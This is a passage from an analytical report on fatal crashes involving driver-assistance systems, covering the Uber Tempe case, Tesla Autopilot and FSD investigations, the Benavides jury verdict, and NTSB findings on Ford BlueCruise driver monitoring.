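Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, referred the criminal case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because it had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. In March 2019 Yavapai's county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). She returned the case to Maricopa and asked for an expert analysis of what the driver should have seen, as Lincoln Daily News' *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018* reported. The request was sensible, given how much darker the road looked on video.

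Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded not guilty (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). Her lawyers argued that Uber should share responsibility because it had not put a second employee in the car and had disabled the automatic braking (IoT World Today, *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, 2023).

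At the hearing, a prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road (WSIU, 2023). That was not quite accurate, because Uber had also given her the second employee's job of recording events, although she was not doing it when the car hit Herzberg. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury decided whether an attentive operator would have avoided the crash, or how much responsibility Uber bore.

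### What changed in testing

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and kept its cars to 25 mph. It put a second employee back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

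Uber also reversed most of the design choices that had mattered in Tempe. It removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

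Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on during automated driving. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system controlled the brakes. The obstacles that had led it to switch off the safeguard were therefore real, but its engineers solved them within nine months. Uber said removing the delay had not caused more false alarms. But this was an easier test than in Tempe, because a car at 25 mph has more time to check what it has detected.

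These changes applied only to Uber. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety report from every company testing such cars. It also asked NHTSA to assess whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including how the company monitored its operators. At the time, these reports were voluntary and NHTSA did not assess them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB also urged Arizona to require companies to explain, before they began testing, how they would deal with inattentive operators.

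## Investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance systems

Five days after the Uber crash in Tempe, a man in California died while supervising his own car. His family could not recall whether he had received any training. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a Level 2 system. Its main parts are a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The NTSB investigated this crash and three others that happened between 2016 and 2019 while Autopilot was in use. NHTSA, which unlike the NTSB can force a carmaker to act, later reviewed hundreds more.

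### Two lorries in Florida

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, an oncoming lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car ran under the trailer at 74 mph and its driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the car had detected the lorry. Tesla had designed the automatic emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, so it did nothing either. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed their emergency braking for crossing traffic at the time.

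The lorry driver should have given way, but the road was straight, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. They had less time than that to react, because a lorry waiting to turn is not a hazard until it moves, but the board concluded that either driver could still have prevented the crash. The Tesla's driver did not brake or steer. His last action, almost two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, although damage to some of his devices made this hard to establish.

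Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings to hold the wheel. Six of these progressed to a chime, and none went further. The driver seems to have touched the wheel just long enough to silence each warning.

Nearly three years later a Model 3 drove under another crossing lorry, in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died. He had switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). The lapse began about two seconds after the automation took over, too soon for the vigilance decrement to explain it. The board blamed overreliance. He could have developed it in the two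 or three months he had owned the car, though his wife described him as vigilant when she rode with him.

The Delray Beach crash would have been harder for a driver to avoid than the Williston crash. Security footage shows the lorry starting to cross, in the dark, no more than about four seconds before the impact. A driver travelling at 69 mph and braking at 7 m/s² would have had to start braking within about 1.8 seconds to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to take evasive action. That is plausible, because braking late or swerving might also have helped, but it is less certain that the driver would have avoided the crash altogether.

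### A mistake the driver had caught before

The Californian crash happened in Mountain View on 23 March 2018. A Model X was following another car at about 65 mph towards a place where an exit lane splits off to the left, leaving a paved triangle with a concrete barrier at its far end. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last six seconds. Autosteer turned left into the triangle 5.9 seconds before impact, probably because the software lost track of the worn lane markings. Two seconds later the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so the cruise control began accelerating towards its set speed of 75 mph. The car gave no warning, the driver did nothing, and the car hit the end of the barrier at 71 mph.

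Four days before he died, the driver texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the barrier "again this morning". Investigators checked the car's logs for 15 of his morning commutes and found two occasions when Autosteer had pulled left at what appeared to be the same spot. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. On the morning he died, a strategy game was open in the foreground on his phone, and the phone was using about as much data as an online game would. Records suggest that he had also played it on his commute on each of the previous four days, including the day he sent the text.

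This case is some evidence against Bastani and Cachon's suggestion that known weak spots are easier to supervise. The driver knew exactly where his car was likely to fail and had caught the error at least twice before, but he still missed it. He may have lost track of where he was while playing, or his earlier catches may have convinced him that he could always correct the car in time.

Two months before the Mountain View crash, a Model S in Culver City was following a large vehicle that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. According to the NTSB, the Tesla then accelerated and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. The car gave a collision warning only half a second before the impact, and nobody reported an injury. Victor and colleagues used almost the same situation on their test track.

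The board's statement of probable cause for the Mountain View crash listed Autopilot steering the car into the triangle first, then the driver's failure to respond. Three months earlier, the board had left the software's failure out of the probable cause in the Uber case. The Mountain View wording is better because it includes both the error and the failure to catch it. The board also found that the driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion in front of the barrier. Another car had crushed the cushion at more than 75 mph 11 days before the Mountain View crash, and that driver survived.

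### Why steering-wheel torque was a poor sign of attention

All four cars estimated the driver's attention from torque, the slight turning force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. Driving is mainly visual, and a hand on the wheel reveals very little about where the driver is looking. In the last minute before the Mountain View crash, the car detected the driver's hands 57% of the time, although he was probably playing a game. Torque sensing can also miss an attentive driver who holds the wheel very lightly.

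The warnings also depended on a timer. At the time of the Mountain View crash, a driver following another vehicle could keep his hands off the wheel for up to three minutes before the car warned him. The driver in that crash received no warnings in the last 15 minutes, although he took his hands off for more than ten seconds at a time. Tesla then shortened the delay. By the time of the Delray Beach crash, a driver at 69 mph would get the first warning after about 25 seconds, in which the car would cover almost half a mile. This was still too late for the driver in that crash, who let go of the wheel less than eight seconds before the impact. A shorter delay may encourage better habits, but it cannot reliably help in an emergency that develops before the warning is due.

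*Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB's summary of its work on automated vehicles, calls steering-wheel monitoring inadequate. A camera can check the driver's eyes instead, though it also has limitations. Victor's experiment suggests that steering-wheel torque would be a poor measure of attention even if it detected the driver's hands perfectly, since requiring drivers to hold the wheel had no apparent benefit.

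After the Williston crash, the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find a better way to sense drivers' attention and to stop their systems from working on unsuitable roads. The other five replied. Tesla had not officially replied by early 2020, but it had argued to investigators that limits on where a system can be used do not apply to Level 2, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", and that Autopilot was also safe on undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive.

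That argument fits the formal division of duties at Level 2. But Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use Autosteer only on roads with entry and exit ramps, and both Florida crashes happened on roads with crossing traffic. The car in Williston could already distinguish between types of road, which it did to set Autopilot's maximum speed, and it allowed up to 90 mph on the road where its driver died.

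### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA's first investigation of Autopilot, which followed the Williston crash, ended in January 2017 without finding a defect. A second initially examined crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency vehicles. In June 2022 NHTSA expanded it into a fuller investigation, EA22-002, which covered about two million cars.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. Investigators studied video, data logs and crash recorders in depth for 446 crashes from 2018 to August 2022. Tesla reported the other 510, from the following year, under an order that requires carmakers to report such crashes. For these, the agency relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, with video and logs for some.

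| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| NHTSA set the crash aside | 489 | 16 |

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that the agency excluded crashes if there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. More than half of the fatal crashes in the original file therefore do not count as evidence against Autopilot. The remaining 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people.

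The frontal crashes provide the best evidence about supervision. In 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with more than ten seconds, and for less than two seconds in only eight. At 70 mph, a driver who sees a stationary obstacle five seconds ahead can stop by braking at 7 m/s² if they start within about 2.8 seconds, which is longer than most drivers in simulators need to take over.

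NHTSA could establish how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not paying enough attention, even though they had satisfied the car's steering-wheel checks.

Inattention is the most likely explanation for most of these crashes, but Victor's experiment showed that a late response does not prove that a driver was looking away. The drivers in that experiment had only about three seconds to respond, though, and it is harder to believe that many people would stare at a stationary lorry for ten seconds without braking. The measurement also relies on hindsight, since investigators knew which object in view would matter.

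The 82% figure covers only drivers who crashed, so it does not measure how often supervisors fail. Suppose Teslas on Autopilot met 10,000 hazards that the system could not handle. If drivers caught 99% of them, there would be 100 crashes, and if they caught half, there would be 5,000. In either case, investigators might find that 82% of the drivers who crashed had braked late or not at all. Manual drivers also hit things they should have seen, and NHTSA's analysis did not include a comparable set of their crashes.

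The crashes on slippery roads are weaker evidence of inattention, because the car usually left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip. Even an alert driver might have had no time to correct it. Often the driver's mistake was using Autopilot in the wet, against Tesla's advice.

### Switching off the steering by accident

In the 111 crashes involving cancelled steering, the drivers apparently did not realise that they had taken over the steering. Turning the wheel firmly enough switched off a Tesla's Autosteer but left the cruise control on. If the driver believed that Autosteer was still working, the car kept its speed with nobody steering and drifted out of its lane, usually off the road. Drivers had little time to discover this mistake, an example of mode confusion. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in depth, 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

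The design made this error easy. To keep Autopilot on, drivers had to turn the wheel slightly to prove that they were there, but turning it a little harder switched off the automated steering and left the rest of the system on.

In the rival systems that NHTSA tested, when a driver adjusted the steering by hand, lane-keeping paused and then resumed automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off. This gave drivers a reason not to join in the steering, the opposite of what Kaber and Endsley had proposed.

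NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and would operate in many conditions. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Rivals preferred words such as "assist".

### Why there is no crash rate

Calculating a crash rate requires a reasonably complete count of crashes and the number of miles driven. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla had a complete count of crashes. Tesla generally receives an automatic report only if a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and the car still needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send it. Only 18% of the crashes that American police record set off an airbag. If crashes on Autopilot are similar, Tesla's automatic reports could miss more than four-fifths of them. Tesla's published crash rates also usually count only crashes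 that set off an airbag or a similar device.

Comparing Tesla's number of reported crashes with other companies' would be unfair to Tesla, because most of the others learn of a crash only when a customer makes a claim, and so may hear about fewer. NHTSA therefore based its finding on what happened in the crashes rather than on the number of reports. It considered details such as how long the hazard was visible and whether an attentive driver could reasonably have avoided the crash.

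NHTSA found repeated cases of drivers who had passed the car's attention checks and then failed to respond. This is enough to show that the car and driver together performed worse than promised. The investigation did not establish whether using Autopilot was more dangerous than driving the same car by hand.

### The recall and Tesla's defence

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023, covering all 2,031,220 of its cars in the United States with any version of Autopilot. The company conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. By July 2025 Tesla had updated 98.6% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers paid more attention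 after the update.

On the day it closed EA22-002, in April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24-009, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that had already been updated, and concerns raised by the agency's first tests of updated cars. It also notes that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The drivers who most need such a safeguard may be the least likely to opt in.

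The 20 crashes occurred in a little over four months, compared with 216 of these kinds that NHTSA had counted in the last year of its main analysis. These counts aren't enough to determine whether the update helped, because the cars received it gradually, some crashes had probably not reached the agency yet, and the number of miles driven is missing. NHTSA had announced no conclusion by late 2025.

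Tesla has always argued in its defence that drivers know their duties. Its manual for the Model X contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations, and drivers had to accept an on-screen notice before using Autosteer. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2019), the company said that Autopilot "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive" and stops working for those who ignore the warnings. It also claimed that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance.

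Tesla's argument depends on drivers paying attention because they were told to. Victor's experiment, in which trained drivers still crashed, is a reason to doubt that instructions are enough. Tesla is right that its drivers had been told, and the driver in Mountain View had seen for himself what could happen if he didn't watch. But if a company can predict that many of its customers will stop watching, a warning may settle who is responsible without preventing many crashes.

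### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can obey traffic lights, change lanes and follow a route through a city. It is still Level 2, and Tesla now adds "Supervised" to its name. Supervising it differs from supervising Autopilot on a motorway because the driver also has to notice when the car is about to break a traffic rule.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). It covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a news agency report reproduced in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) ("US to investigate nearly 2.9 million Teslas with 'Full Self-Driving'"). In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle.

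Drivers can easily see a red light, but it is hard for them to know when to intervene. To stop at the line, a car travelling at 45 mph has to start braking about 67 metres away if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², or about 29 metres away if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s². A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake normally therefore has less than two seconds between noticing that it hasn't and having to brake hard. Drivers can avoid the problem by braking early at every red light, but then they get little use out of the system.

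The other investigation concerns poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, and it initially covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026 the agency escalated the investigation and expanded it to 3.2 million cars, as Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports. NHTSA was concerned that FSD might not detect when poor visibility impaired its perception, or might not warn the driver. The driver may also have trouble seeing in these conditions.

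In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, cited videos of drivers apparently asleep in moving Teslas and asked whether NHTSA had tested the cars' safeguards against drivers who cover the camera or wear sunglasses. Tesla still said that both Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

Reports of deaths have continued. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash on Route 55 that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes found in federal records. Tesla's reports state that one of the systems was engaged, but much of the other information is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell from these records whether the car made an error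 or how long its driver had to correct it.

### An override in Texas

A crash in Katy, Texas, shows that describing a driver-assistance system as "engaged" can leave much unresolved. On 19 June 2026 a Model 3 went straight on at the end of a residential street instead of turning right and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

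NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report published on 15 July, confirmed that the driver had engaged FSD, but the car's data showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had already said much the same in a post, adding that the accelerator was still down after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July (Covering Katy).

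Fortune (2026) said the finding suggested that the software was not to blame, which is reasonable. The Next Web went further and said that the NTSB had found the driver responsible. But the board has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. He may have intended to speed, mistaken one pedal for the other or lost consciousness with his foot down.

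If FSD would otherwise have taken the corner safely, the supervisor's intervention caused this death, which is the kind of harm counted as w in the earlier model. A driver who can override the car at any moment can make it do something far more dangerous than it would have done alone, although people usually discuss supervision as if the only danger were that the driver does too little.

### Sharing the blame in court

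A driver's foot on the accelerator was also central to *Benavides v. Tesla*, the most important court case so far about who is to blame when supervision fails. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's speed. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

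In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one-third to Tesla. No jury had divided responsibility in the Uber case. The Miami jury put compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla said it would appeal. It argued that McGee alone was at fault, because he was speeding, had overridden Autopilot and was looking for his phone rather than watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. Two years before Benavides died, the NTSB had made a complaint similar to the second one in response to the Williston crash.

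Tesla's strongest argument is that McGee was holding down the accelerator and so had taken over part of the driving. That makes it harder to describe him as a passive supervisor whom the machine had lulled into inattention. But he had taken over only the speed, and may still have been relying on the car to steer and to brake for obstacles while he looked for his phone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to McGee, but did not accept that a carmaker has no responsibility for driver failures it could have predicted. His share of the blame reduced the compensatory damages that Tesla had to pay, but not the punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of its bill.

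## The Ford BlueCruise crashes and the limits of driver monitoring

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to monitor drivers' attention better and keep their systems off unsuitable roads. Ford was not among them because it did not yet sell a Level 2 system. When Ford later introduced BlueCruise, its hands-free mode met both requests. The mode works only on mapped motorways, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head.

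Early in 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles within eight days of each other, killing three people. According to the NTSB, neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collisions. Both cars had been monitoring their drivers' eyes, so the crashes are a good test of whether monitoring can make up for the weaknesses of human supervision.

### San Antonio

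At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit the back of a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. Investigators could not establish why he had stopped, but his blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

The Ford's driver had plenty of time to stop. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for the last 400 metres or so, which the Ford covered in about 12 seconds. He could have stopped in time by braking at 7 m/s² from 2.4 seconds before the impact, so he had more than nine seconds to notice the Honda and react. Shortly before, another driver, whose car had no cruise control, had avoided the Honda with a quick lane change.

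The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He had bought the car new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. The NTSB concluded that he understood BlueCruise and its limitations. He told Ford afterwards that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He had a motive to say so, but he may have believed it, since Endsley found that people are poor judges of their own awareness.

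### How a glance reset the timer

BlueCruise warns drivers who look away from the road for five straight seconds. If they still don't look back, the warnings become more insistent, and eventually the car slows down. The San Antonio driver received two audible warnings in the last half-minute, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. He must have looked up after each one, because the warnings would otherwise have escalated.

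The car also recorded where he looked during the last five seconds. The distances below assume a constant speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
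| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He therefore looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one second. One passage of the NTSB report gives the total for the road as at most 0.4 seconds, but that was the longest single glance, and the itemised glances add up to one second.

Any look at the road that lasted at least 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer. All three of his glances at the road were long enough, so the timer never reached five seconds. The system recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further warning. His individual looks at the screen were not especially long; NHTSA's guidelines for built-in screens accept glances of up to two seconds.

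Such short glances at the road are of little use to a driver who expects it to be clear. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched very brief clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. In an earlier study, where half of the scenes contained a hazard, people could detect the hazards from less than half a second of video. A driver on a quiet motorway at night rarely meets a hazard, so the 1% condition is a much closer comparison.

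Drivers also find it hard to tell at a glance that a distant car has stopped, because they judge this largely from how fast its image grows. During the driver's first 0.4-second glance, the Honda's image would have grown by only about an eighth. If he had kept looking for two seconds, it would have more than doubled, and he would still have had time to brake hard or swerve, though not to stop.

### Applying the Euro NCAP rule

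Euro NCAP, whose safety ratings influence what carmakers sell in Europe, has stricter criteria. It expects the car to warn a driver who looks away for three seconds. It also counts repeated short glances away as distraction if they add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have been long enough to reset it.

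The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which would put him well over the limit. It added the four seconds in the table to the two long looks away that triggered the warnings, each lasting either five or eight seconds. But the first warning came 29 seconds before the impact, so nearly all of the look that triggered it came before the 30-second period. Counting only the time within that period gives about 10 to 13 seconds, plus any looks away that the car did not record.

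He therefore probably still exceeded the limit, but not by much. A single two-second look at the road between the warnings would also have reset the count, and the data do not show whether he took one. The rule would clearly have been better than Ford's at identifying his behaviour as distraction, but it may not have produced a warning in time.

The three-second limit might have helped more, because it would have moved his last warning from 8 seconds before the impact to between 10 and 13 seconds before, about when the Honda came into view. But he had enough time to stop even after the warning he received. He looked up, apparently did not recognise the danger, and looked back at the screen.

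### Philadelphia

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise in her Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died, one while standing beside the cars and the other while getting out.

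The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment.

The monitoring system recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the impact. But a photograph its camera took two seconds before the impact shows her holding what looks like a phone. Phone records show no call or text at the time, although they would not reveal the use of most apps. Investigators later tested another Mach-E and found that its software, which used gaze direction as evidence of attention, could classify a driver who was looking at a phone as looking at the road.

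Speed also mattered a great deal. The Elantra would have been in view for about 160 metres if nothing else blocked the view. At 45 mph, a driver who could brake at 7 m/s² would have had 6.5 seconds to react before having to brake. At 71 mph, the driver would have had only 2.8 seconds, about as long as an average takeover in simulator studies. A car ahead of the Ford swerved round the stopped vehicles at the last moment and may have hidden them for part of that time. The NTSB says that an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit would probably have had time to respond, but even a sober, attentive driver might not have been able to stop from 71 mph.

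It is hard to say how much the automation contributed to the Philadelphia crash, because people also drive drunk and too fast in ordinary cars. About 30% of American road deaths occur in crashes involving alcohol. The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction partly to overreliance on BlueCruise, citing her probable phone use and a warning 26 seconds before the crash. But it never interviewed her and could not establish how much experience she had with the system. The San Antonio crash is therefore much better evidence about supervision. The Philadelphia crash mainly shows what the driver-monitoring camera could miss, including drunkenness, which Ford had not designed it to detect.

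### The hazard the cars were likely to miss

Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have detected that vehicle moving. Ford designed it this way because sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason can cause a rear-end crash. In the owner's manual, Ford warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system but does not mention this limitation. Hands-free driving is available up to 80 mph, so drivers were the main protection against hitting a stopped car at motorway speeds, but Ford had not clearly told them this.

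Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on in both cars. It brakes only when it detects a hazard with high confidence, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to respond to a stationary car at night at such speeds. In Philadelphia, the car did not register the Elantra as a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact.

Stopped vehicles are a common problem for driver-assistance systems, as in the Culver City crash. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the agency is investigating a third company's system after five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11.

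Better automatic braking might therefore save more lives than better driver-monitoring cameras, and it would not depend on what the driver was looking at. From September 2029, an American rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to brake automatically at up to 90 mph. The rule does not specify how much a car must slow down from speeds above 62 mph. But the NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had braked at the same distance as a car that just met the 62 mph requirement, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. In one study of American crash data, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower.

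### Standards in America and Europe

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. The main alternatives are a European law and two rating schemes.

| Body | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US government | No standard | |
| European Union | Law, for new models since 2024 and all new cars since July 2026 | Gaze monitoring and distraction warnings, in both manual and partly automated driving |
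| Euro NCAP | Condition of its top safety rating | Long looks away, repeated short glances and phone use |
| IIHS | Published rating | Accuracy of eye and head tracking, response to a phone-like object in the driver's hand, and resistance to attempts to trick the system |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, first rated the safeguards of partly automated cars in 2024. Only one of 14 systems earned an "acceptable" rating. These ratings are still immature. The NTSB said that IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports sometimes disagreed about the same vehicle. Both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals, so a relatively good system can still have the weaknesses that the two crashes revealed.

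In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that a car can earn five stars from the US government without any collision-prevention technology. She owns a Level 2 Subaru and often uses its adaptive cruise control, but avoids its lane-centring feature because, she said, "I will get distracted".

### What better monitoring could achieve

The case for better monitoring is fairly strong. In San Antonio, the camera worked well, but the rule Ford applied to its data was at fault. The car recorded the driver looking away for four out of five seconds, and different software could have used the same measurements to warn the driver. Euro NCAP already tests for phone use and accumulated glances, so carmakers do not need to wait for new technology.

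Drivers can adapt to a stricter rule too. Homendy cites research by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found time to do other things between them. The NTSB also cites a study in which drivers using a hands-on system received a first warning to hold the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. Some of them may have come to treat the warning as a routine prompt to touch the wheel. Under Euro NCAP's rule, drivers could similarly learn to look up for two seconds and then go back to their screens. This would still be an improvement, because a driver can notice much in two seconds that they would miss in 0.2.

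Victor and colleagues' experiment showed a more basic limitation, which is that a camera can measure a driver's gaze but not their understanding. If the trained drivers who glanced away had crashed at the same rate as those who kept looking ahead, there would have been about 12 crashes instead of 16. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but three-quarters of the crashes would remain. The numbers are small and the experiment was artificial, so the proportion on real roads could be very different.

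Monitoring should therefore raise the catch rate where drivers fail because they are looking elsewhere. It will do much less for drivers who are drunk, or who see the obstacle but expect the car to brake, so the NTSB prefers to combine monitoring with designs that keep drivers involved. One such design lets drivers share the steering with the car, though this is of little use in a hands-free system.

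### The recommendations and the response

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitoring systems in all new Level 2 cars that warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and warn early enough to minimize the time drivers spend looking away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, to stop drivers from switching off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and to limit speeding. The car has an optional feature that adjusts its speed to the posted limit, but drivers can set it to exceed that limit by 20 mph. In Philadelphia, it would still have allowed 65 mph in a 45 mph zone.

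The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, but it cannot force anyone to comply. Its requests to Ford cover only new vehicles, so Mach-Es already on the road might keep the old timer even if Ford complies fully.

According to CBT News, Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol. That is a reasonable point about the Philadelphia crash, but it doesn't explain the one in San Antonio, where police checked the Ford's driver and found no signs of intoxication.

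NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. In January 2025 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, according to an NHTSA summary. In June 2025 it asked Ford for more information, citing four frontal collisions, two of them fatal (NHTSA, 2025). The investigation does not appear to have led to a recall by early December 2026.

Neither Ford nor the government has a reliable count of BlueCruise crashes. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported 35 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, while Tesla had reported 2,439. The NTSB attributes much of this difference to Tesla's automatic crash reports. It therefore asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer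 of serious crashes and to record what the automation and its monitoring system were doing.

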